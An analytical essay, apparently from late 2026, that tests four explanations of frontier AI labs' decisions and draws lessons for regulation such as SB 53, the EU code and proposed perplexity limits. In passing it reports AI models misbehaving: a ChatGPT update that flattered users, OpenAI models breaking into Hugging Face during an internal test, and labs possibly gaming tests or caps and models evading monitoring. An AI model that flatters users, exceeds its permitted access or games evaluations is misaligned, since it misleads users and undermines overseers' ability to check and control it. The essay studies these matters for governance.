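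The accord explains OpenAI's terms better than copying does. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to match Anthropic, it should have offered similar terms, but it offered narrower ones, which were enough to satisfy the accord. Caution about security would also produce narrow terms in a first trial. Copying or competition explains the promise, and earlier plans explain how both companies could start within about a month of each other. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, and the terms of that agreement should help show whether OpenAI was starting small or backing away from its promise.

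### The stock market listing and the charge of racing

Anthropic made these promises while preparing to sell shares to the public, which sceptics could see as another motive. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. By November 24 they counted more than 1,000 signatures.

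Amodei's second essay answers the charge, though he may not have written it for that purpose. He denies that his "race to the top" is a rush to finish safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He also says that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely. Critics can reply that Anthropic itself decides whether it can. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

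The timing of Anthropic's training delay is weak evidence about the role of its stock market listing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the essay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Sceptics can say that Anthropic kept bad news from investors who value speed, but if it had announced the delay before the debut, they could have called the announcement advertising to investors who value caution.

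The costs are more informative. Holding back general releases reduces sales just when new shareholders are watching them, although those shareholders can't outvote the founders. The statement's critics might still have hurried the announcement, but they probably didn't cause the delay, because Anthropic would have had to decide within days to move a run due that same month. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be better evidence of conviction than the original six weeks, especially if a rival released a stronger model in the meantime.

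## Which explanation predicts best

None of the four explanations made more than two of the seven outcomes likely. In the table, "likely" means someone who held only that explanation would have expected the outcome beforehand, and "unlikely" means they would have expected it not to happen. "Allowed" means the explanation fits the outcome but would have fitted a different one about as well. Imitation covers all three sources of isomorphism, including government pressure.

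| Outcome | Strategy | Routine | Internal politics | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google rush out chatbots, 2022–23 | Likely: each feared losing ground to a rival | Unlikely: executives overrode schedules and reviews | Allowed: Google's reviewers objected but had no veto | Allowed: it fits the "experiment" label better than the dates |
| OpenAI's board fires Altman and takes him back, 2023 | Unlikely: a calculating board would have prepared for the staff's reaction | Unlikely: OpenAI had no procedure for removing a founder | Likely: staff and Microsoft had more leverage than the directors | Unlikely: no rival had set a recent example |
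| Twelve companies publish safety frameworks, 2023–25 | Allowed: a framework cost little and pleased governments | Unlikely: most companies had nothing similar to build on | Allowed: safety staff may have pushed for one, but few disputes became public | Likely: governments, advisers and earlier policies all pushed the same way |
| OpenAI releases a flattering ChatGPT update, 2025 | Allowed: flattery raised usage but risked ridicule | Likely: no test for sycophancy could block a launch | Allowed: testers had doubts, but nobody seems to have bargained | Unlikely: OpenAI could have copied Anthropic's test |
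| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026 | Likely: the promise might soon have forced an expensive pause | Allowed: staff repaired an awkward policy that had not failed in public | Allowed: Karnofsky pushed for the change, but no faction visibly lost | Allowed: Google DeepMind had taken a similar step a year earlier |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, then both labs accept limits on new models, 2026 | Allowed: complying paid, but refusing risked billions | Allowed: the two restrictions were already policy | Allowed: staff probably backed the refusal, but nobody has reported a dispute | Allowed: government pressure fits June but not February |
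| OpenAI pauses twice and Anthropic delays a training run, 2026 | Allowed: short delays cost little | Likely: two of the three stops followed visible failures | Allowed: employees petitioned, but the effect is unclear | Allowed: OpenAI paused first, but Anthropic declined to copy its August pause |

Ranking the explanations by these labels can favor one that is merely hard to contradict. Suppose "likely" means a probability of 0.6, "allowed" 0.3 and "unlikely" 0.1, the four explanations start out equally probable, and the cases are independent. Multiplying the figures then gives internal politics 54%, strategy 36%, imitation 6% and routine 4%. Internal politics comes first, although it made only one outcome likely, because no outcome counts strongly against it. Bendor and Hammond criticized this looseness.

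Such a flexible model should give each outcome a lower probability. If "allowed" is worth only 0.2 for internal politics, that explanation's share falls to 9% and strategy's rises to 71%. Applying the same reduction to strategy, which is nearly as flexible, leaves no explanation with more than 33%. The ranking therefore depends on a figure that nobody can measure.

### Different decisions, different explanations

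The explanations predict better when each is applied to a different kind of decision. Strategy best predicts the timing of releases, as when Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft's event. Imitation best predicts the wording of rules, because odd phrases spread from one company's policy to another's. Internal politics best predicts who holds power.

Routine best predicts which faults a lab catches. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* adds that a lab's ordinary organization can keep safety researchers' concerns from the people who decide on releases, even when everyone acts in good faith. In April 2025 someone with authority at OpenAI apparently heard the testers' concern but gave the usage figures more weight, so routine also affected what counted as good evidence.

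How a lab responds to the state depends on whether it can lawfully refuse. Legal force is enough to explain why Anthropic withdrew its models in June, but conviction explains its February refusal better than strategy, routine, internal politics or imitation does. Companies also differ in how willing they are to delay. OpenAI stopped work after something went wrong, as routine predicts, whereas Anthropic delayed without an incident, which looks more like a mixture of strategy and conviction.

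Each of these matches rests on one or two cases, so some may be coincidences, but there is a reason to expect a pattern. Bendor and Hammond describe a 1975 study in which Kohl tested several models of how presidents deal with subordinates. Bureaucratic politics was common mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it. If labs are similar, strategy should explain the decisions that chief executives watch closely, such as a major launch, and routine or internal bargaining should explain the ones they barely notice, such as a model update. Everyone was paying attention to the Altman crisis, but no leader could settle it because the dispute was over who would be in charge.

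### How the explanations combine

Amodei's "race to the top" theory predicts that Anthropic will adopt a practice for strategic reasons and that its rivals will follow through imitation or competition. Amodei thinks people underestimate these effects because they are implicit and decentralized. On this theory, a lab should publicize its safety practices and hide anything that would help rivals build stronger models. Anthropic did roughly this in the autumn, when it advertised its embedded evaluators but redacted much of what they found. Ordinary commercial secrecy would also explain the redactions, so the publicity is better evidence for the theory.

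Routine can also determine what evidence each side has in an internal dispute. OpenAI's release procedure had given the product team usage figures and the expert testers only impressions before anyone argued about the flattering update. An organization's structure also affects bargaining. In a study of the 1950 US defence budget that Bendor and Hammond discuss, Schilling argued that merging the armed services into new commands would not end their rivalries but would change which disputes reached the top. If OpenAI moved its tone testers into the product team, their disputes with the product staff would take place within one team, and executives might never hear of them.

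### Forecasts that need no theory

A useful theory should beat forecasts that anyone could make without it. Three simple ones are that a lab repeats its last choice, matches its nearest rival within three months, or does what earns it most. Here is how they do on one decision from each case:

| Decision | Repeats its last choice | Matches its nearest rival | Does what earns most |
|---|---|---|---|
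| Google announces Bard | Wrong | Right | Right |
| OpenAI takes Altman back | Wrong | No forecast | Right |
| Google DeepMind publishes a safety framework | Wrong | Wrong | No forecast |
| OpenAI releases the flattering update | Right | No forecast | Right |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Anthropic delays its training run | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

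The earnings rule correctly predicts four of the six decisions, more than any of the theories, though a theory's prediction could be a noncommittal "allowed" and the rule's could not. Both of its mistakes are about Anthropic decisions that conviction could plausibly explain. But the score depends on which decisions are in the table. If Anthropic's choice to keep Claude private in 2022 replaced Google's launch of Bard, the rule would be right about only three of the six.

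The rule that a lab will repeat what it did last time scores badly mainly because people write about the decisions where labs changed course. Suppose a lab makes 100 decisions about tests and releases in a year and changes course in ten of them. The rule would be right 90 times, but a historian who studied only the ten changes would score it zero.

The matching rule predicts what labs say better than what they do. More than two months before Anthropic announced its training delay, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the two chief executives agreed on slowing down.

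### How the models do elsewhere

Research on other kinds of organization gives little reason to trust any of the models very far. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) compared ways of predicting decisions in eight conflicts. Game theorists got 31% of their 102 forecasts right, and students who used no formal method got 32% of 357 right. When people role-played the conflicts, 62% of the 105 resulting forecasts were right. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) had already warned that game theory's apparent advantage over unaided judgement in an earlier study by Green might be illusory, because the study was biased in favour of game theory.

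These results count against experts' use of game theory more than against the idea that people act strategically. The role players may have done better because they had to respond to one another's moves, and such exchanges are hard to work out alone. People playing Amodei, Altman and Hegseth might have forecast the Pentagon dispute better than someone using a payoff table, although they would not have known what the three men knew.

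Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, combined 234 results from 51 studies of isomorphism, the tendency of organizations to become alike. The average correlation between pressure and similarity was 0.07 for coercive pressure, 0.09 for mimetic and 0.10 for normative. Even a correlation of 0.10, when squared, accounts for only 1% of the variation. The effects were weaker in private organizations, in the United States and in studies that followed organizations over time. Most frontier labs are private American companies, so imitation may explain even less of their behaviour. The published version, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009), also describes the influence of social structure as weak.

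An effect that is weak on average can still be strong in some settings. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024) found that financial organizations had converged on similar human oversight, testing rules and decentralized governance for AI risks. Participants linked the oversight and testing to pressure from regulators. Banks have been closely regulated for much longer than AI labs, so coercive pressure could become a better predictor of the labs' behaviour if legislators pass stricter laws.

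Labs' record on past promises also provides a base rate. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their White House commitments. The average score was 53%, but only 17% on the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Someone who knows only that a lab has promised something should therefore expect roughly even odds of finding public evidence that it followed through, and much lower odds if the promise concerns security.

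### What seven cases can't settle

The most worrying pattern in the scores is that each explanation did best where the main sources favoured it. Internal politics predicted best in the Altman case, which people described under oath in a lawsuit about personal trust. Routine predicted best in the case with a detailed postmortem. Strategy did well on the pause commitment, for which Anthropic published its reasons, and imitation did well on the frameworks, where the evidence consists of published policies. Each explanation may therefore seem to suit a kind of decision partly because it suits the kind of document available about that decision. The New York Times investigation of the flattering update is somewhat reassuring, because routine was still the best explanation after its interviews with employees were taken into account.

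Better access would not remove all the doubt. METR wrote of its November assessment that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) suggests classifying companies' decisions by the kind of reasoning behind them, such as that of a market or a profession. One of its methods is to count phrases in company documents that indicate each kind of reasoning, but a company that wrote for investors would look more commercial than one that wrote for regulators.

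The cases are not independent either, because the labs influence one another in both directions. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) points out that OpenAI published a new safety framework on November 18, and that its chief scientist proposed a common measure of capability on November 22. Amodei's second essay credits OpenAI, in a footnote, with having assessed the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. OpenAI published its proposals on limiting AI on November 30, within hours of that essay. An account that started there would make OpenAI look like the imitator and get the direction of influence partly wrong.

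Predictions made in advance test explanations more fairly than hindsight does, because hindsight makes every explanation look better. The employees' power over OpenAI's board seemed obvious once their letter had worked, but Sutskever had not expected it, even though he knew the company far better than any outsider.

### Predictions for 2027

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a good subject for a prediction because it is new, specific and easy to copy. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the promise and considers it hopelessly inadequate. The wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so another lab could copy the wording and then decide that its next model does not qualify.

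Even a short wait would slow a lab down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that keeping the wait in place while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model from the same forecasting group to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A lab that waited alone could therefore lose a good part of a three-month lead.

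| Question | Strategy | Routine | Internal politics | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 30, 2027, will OpenAI or Google DeepMind publicly adopt a wait of at least 14 days? | No, unless a law or agreement binds rivals too | No, unless a new model causes an incident during research | Only at a lab where safety staff gain power | Yes, probably of exactly 14 days |
| By June 30, 2027, will OpenAI give an outside evaluator access close to METR's at Anthropic? | Only if narrower terms cost it recruits or customers | No, it will extend the pilot with small changes | Only if the board's safety committee insists | Yes |
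| If a rival releases a stronger model by January 31, 2027, will Anthropic extend its training delay? | No | Only if its own checks are unfinished | Only if safety staff prevail over capabilities staff | Only if the rival is delaying too |
| On December 31, 2027, will Anthropic still have a 14-day wait? | No, if rivals have not joined and its lead has shrunk | Yes, unchanged | Yes, unless its main supporters leave | It will have moved towards whatever most labs do |

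Internal politics gives mostly conditional predictions, because they depend on who will gain power. The 1,386 employees of frontier companies who have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asked the US government to support tools for slowing development, but did not ask their employers to slow down alone. They also said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This suggests that even if these employees gained more influence, many might not use it to demand a delay that rivals had not accepted.

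A rough forecast for the first question in the table can combine all four explanations. Suppose strategy starts with a weight of 0.4, routine 0.25, imitation 0.2 and internal politics 0.15, and that they give adoption by June a probability of 10%, 10%, 60% and 25%. The combined probability is:

(0.4 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.15 × 0.25) ≈ 0.22

The weight on imitation should rise from 0.2 to about 0.54 if either rival adopts the wait, and fall to about 0.10 if neither does. The weights are judgements, but anyone who prefers different ones can write them down now and repeat the calculation in July.

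The details of an adoption would also matter. A rival that chose exactly 14 days and repeated Anthropic's wording would probably be copying. One that announced a wait after losing several researchers to Anthropic would more likely be competing for staff. Amodei has asked Congress for a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that calls for new restrictions are building in Washington. If a law passed before rivals adopted a wait, their adoption would show only that they were complying with it.

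This does not mean that AI development will slow down much. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports a panel's forecast on AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The panel saw a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay it by a year or more. Even if every lab copied Anthropic's wait, the delay could be much shorter than a year.

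The December question may be the best test of routine. Constantin reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it may get longer. If Anthropic's wait is still exactly 14 days at the end of 2027, even though its models improved a great deal and its rivals changed their rules that year, habit will be a more likely explanation than calculation.

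## What each explanation implies for governance

Each explanation points to a different way of influencing a lab. A fine can change what an executive wants to do, but it won't help much if the problem is that nobody ran the right test. Most laws and proposals so far mix several approaches, and few specify which view of the labs they are based on.

### If labs act strategically

Governments can change the payoffs. In the two-lab game, each lab gained 1 by proceeding, whatever its rival did. Suppose a regulator now fines any lab that proceeds without the required safety work, and the fine costs the lab 2:

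| | Lab B delays | Lab B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A delays** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **Lab A proceeds** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

With a fine on every lab that proceeds, A gets 3 for delaying and 2 for proceeding if B delays, and 0 for delaying and −1 for proceeding if B proceeds. A therefore does better by delaying whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both delay and neither pays the fine. The earlier version of the game lowered the payoff only for a lab that proceeded alone, so two labs that distrusted each other could still both proceed.

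The regulator also has to catch offenders. With a fine of 2, it must catch them more than half the time for the expected fine to exceed the gain of 1. With a fine of 10, any detection rate above 10% would work. Mutual limits between labs need checks for the same reason. If the fine applies to A but not to B, A delays and gets nothing while B gets 4. Where B is a Chinese company, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and better protection of American labs' secrets, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

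Tort liability, which lets people sue a company whose carelessness harmed them, already works this way. The families suing OpenAI rely on it. Amodei wants to keep it alongside any new regulation, so that obeying the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. One likely reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a model had a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but the expected loss to a company worth $1 trillion would be at most $10 billion.

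Penalties have the least effect when nobody is weighing the consequences of a decision. A larger fine would probably not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the update that made its model flatter users, because OpenAI had no test for flattery and the figures its managers saw were good. Penalties also don't easily sway people who act from conviction, as Hegseth found when he threatened Anthropic.

### If routine decides

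If routine explains a lab's decisions, the aim is to change the procedure by requiring particular tests, incident reports, and a stage at which a bad result stops the launch. That stage matters as much as the tests, because tests can be run without the power to stop a launch. OpenAI's hallucination tests in April 2025, for example, could not normally block a release.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state. Each report should help the company and the state find the missing check. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake. A reporting rule covers only the kinds of event its drafters thought of, so it can miss the same kinds of event as a lab's own checklist.

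Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives a good reason not to write detailed rules too early. In 2023 and 2024, he recalls, it was unclear what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have created useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for mandatory testing like that for aircraft.

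If labs act strategically, they will treat a required test as an obstacle. A company can train its model to do well on the test, or describe a new model as a minor update that doesn't need it. If a lab's decisions come from internal bargaining, the product team may win the argument over the pass mark. A regulator that sets the pass mark itself avoids some of these problems, but then has to revise it every time the models improve.

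### If insiders bargain

A law can strengthen the position of particular people inside a lab. OpenAI's directors had the power to fire Altman in 2023 but depended on him for much of their information. With their own access to staff and test results, they might have intervened earlier and over a smaller problem. A safety officer with a veto would have made more difference at Google, whose reviewers could only advise on Bard.

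SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which makes it less risky for employees to go over an executive's head. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The narrower definition is a weakness because the first person to notice a skipped test may be an engineer with no official safety role.

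Krasner's objection applies to all of these measures. If the chief executive chooses the safety officer, a stronger veto gives the chief executive more reason to choose somebody who will never use it. It would help if only the board could appoint or remove the officer. Giving insiders more power also achieves little if they already agree with the company's strategy, and whistleblowers can't report a danger that nobody inside has noticed.

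### If labs imitate

If labs imitate each other, the best target is whatever the other labs will copy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an official template for them to copy. It sets out how companies can meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most dangerous models. GovAI traces SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules back to the labs' own safety frameworks, of which Anthropic's was the first. Improving the first document of a new kind may therefore improve several laws as well. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better than its own and cost about the same.

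Legislators also copy each other, and OpenAI is trying to use this. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*) that the company wants the big states to "mirror each other", creating a national standard without Congress. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, says OpenAI worked to weaken both California's law and New York's, but he was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed an Illinois bill that added mandatory outside audits.

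A lab that imitates another's framework may copy the document without adopting the practices it describes. Anthropic and OpenAI both now have a separate framework for legal compliance alongside their older voluntary one, so the legal version can shrink to the minimum without anyone announcing weaker commitments. To detect decoupling, where practice departs from written policy, an auditor should ask for evidence that a company can't produce just by writing it, such as the records of a launch delayed by a failed test.

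If labs act from strategy rather than imitation, one lab's good example may have no effect on the others. Anthropic, for instance, declined to copy the first of OpenAI's two pauses. A common template also spreads its mistakes, since a danger the code omits may be missing from every company's policy.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The main provisions of the first two laws and the EU code rely on different explanations:

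| Provision | Where it appears | Explanation it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU code | Imitation: rivals and critics can compare the texts |
| Incident reports | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU code | Routine: a failure leads to a repair |
| Regular risk reports | SB 53 (quarterly), EU code | Routine: staff have to look for problems on schedule |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 | Internal politics: objectors have less to lose |
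| Fines | SB 53, RAISE Act, the AI Act behind the EU code | Strategy: breaking the rules costs money |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act's requirements bind companies either way, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026 under the act's timetable. California is still working out how to implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026, Carnegie Endowment) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad, as one would expect if governments copy one another.

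The American laws do least to change the labs' payoffs. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion would earn in about 14 minutes, so the fine adds almost nothing to the penalty in the two-lab game. Breaking the law would also hurt a company's reputation, which makes the full penalty larger. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. This is some evidence for the strategy explanation, because a calculating company should fight hardest against the provisions that would hurt it most.

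### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Two of them mainly address routine. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test the models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. A third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, which is mainly a check on decoupling.

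The other two principles are about strategy. One is a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a mandatory wait before a much stronger model can help build its successors. The other would control how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei wrote that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. If each of five labs had an independent 90% chance of keeping a voluntary promise, there would be a 59% chance that all five kept it.

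Amodei's proposals have become stricter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. By November he wanted this power to cover training and internal use as well. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which a power over public releases alone would not have covered. Amodei also asked for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which Anthropic had reason to want after the government forced it to withdraw its models in June.

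None of the five principles is mainly about who holds power inside a lab. This may be because evaluators and regulators could make internal vetoes less necessary, but a chief executive also has little reason to propose limits on their own power. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the principles. It already has embedded evaluators and a 14-day wait, so a law requiring both would be less of a burden for it than for some of its rivals.

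Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that they will try to regulate AI but the Trump administration will veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate on safety. If Congress does act, Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A single national ceiling would instead give labs another standard to which they could lower their practices.

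### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's proposal is mainly an attempt to get labs to accept shared limits. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes that labs agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that they pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

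But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Without checks or penalties, a strategic lab's incentives don't change, so it should still proceed. The proposal could work in this form only if labs follow one another's example or their leaders believe in it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes the current text, though the proposal could become a real limit if the labs agreed on a number and an inspector.

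OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures, although he knew they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He expects models to gain further transformative abilities as log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and he wants developers to agree on a limit they will not cross until they have, for example, a better way to monitor models' reasoning.

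Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, even though it predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit.

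Anthropic therefore had its own reason to dislike the yardstick, but Jared Kaplan's objections don't depend on that reason. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. This kind of exchange makes restraint easier in a repeated game, because each lab can see more of what the other is doing.

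His first objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

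Kaplan also thinks a lab could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that can never write the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter zero probability. They think outside auditors could catch a trick this crude by reading the training code and data, but that cheating may be hard to define in subtler cases.

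Kaplan's last objection is that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

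The limit would still have some use. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity had improved 52% as fast as the best models overall. If that also holds for the leading labs, which he says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, preferably together with others. They worry that labs would keep discovering better training methods that the cap stopped them from using. A company that later broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly.

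### Measures that help or hinder one another

Outside evaluators with good access are useful under all four explanations. They raise the chance of catching a lab that breaks a rule, and they may notice a danger that no team is assigned to handle. They can also give directors information that executives don't control, and compare a published policy with what staff actually do. A required stopping point before launch is nearly as widely useful, because it makes a check part of the routine and gives safety staff a time when others have to listen to them. Both measures depend on someone having the authority to act on a bad result.

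Penalties can discourage candid reporting. Suppose a lab is fined 10 if it reports a fault, but has a 20% chance of being fined 30 if it hides it. Hiding the fault costs 6 on average, so a calculating lab will hide it. The regulator could lower the fine for self-reported faults below 6, or raise the chance of discovery above one in three. If the fault was an honest oversight, the fine deters nothing and may deprive the regulator of its best source of information. Anthropic's old pause commitment similarly discouraged candor within the company, because declaring a danger would have been so expensive. A government power to block training could bring the problem back unless outsiders judge the tests, as Amodei proposes.

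Liability can also weaken the safety staff it is supposed to help. Google's reviewers wrote that Bard was not ready. A company that expects lawsuits may prefer that reviewers raise such doubts by phone, which would let executives overrule them without a written record. A law could keep internal risk assessments out of court, but that would deprive plaintiffs such as the families suing OpenAI of evidence.

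Common standards make labs easier to compare, which helps if labs tend to copy one another, but they also encourage every lab to run the same tests and miss the same faults. A regulator could ease this trade-off by setting a minimum set of tests and asking each lab to add some of its own. Other labs could learn from the extra tests only if the regulator published them, but then any lab could also train its model to pass them.
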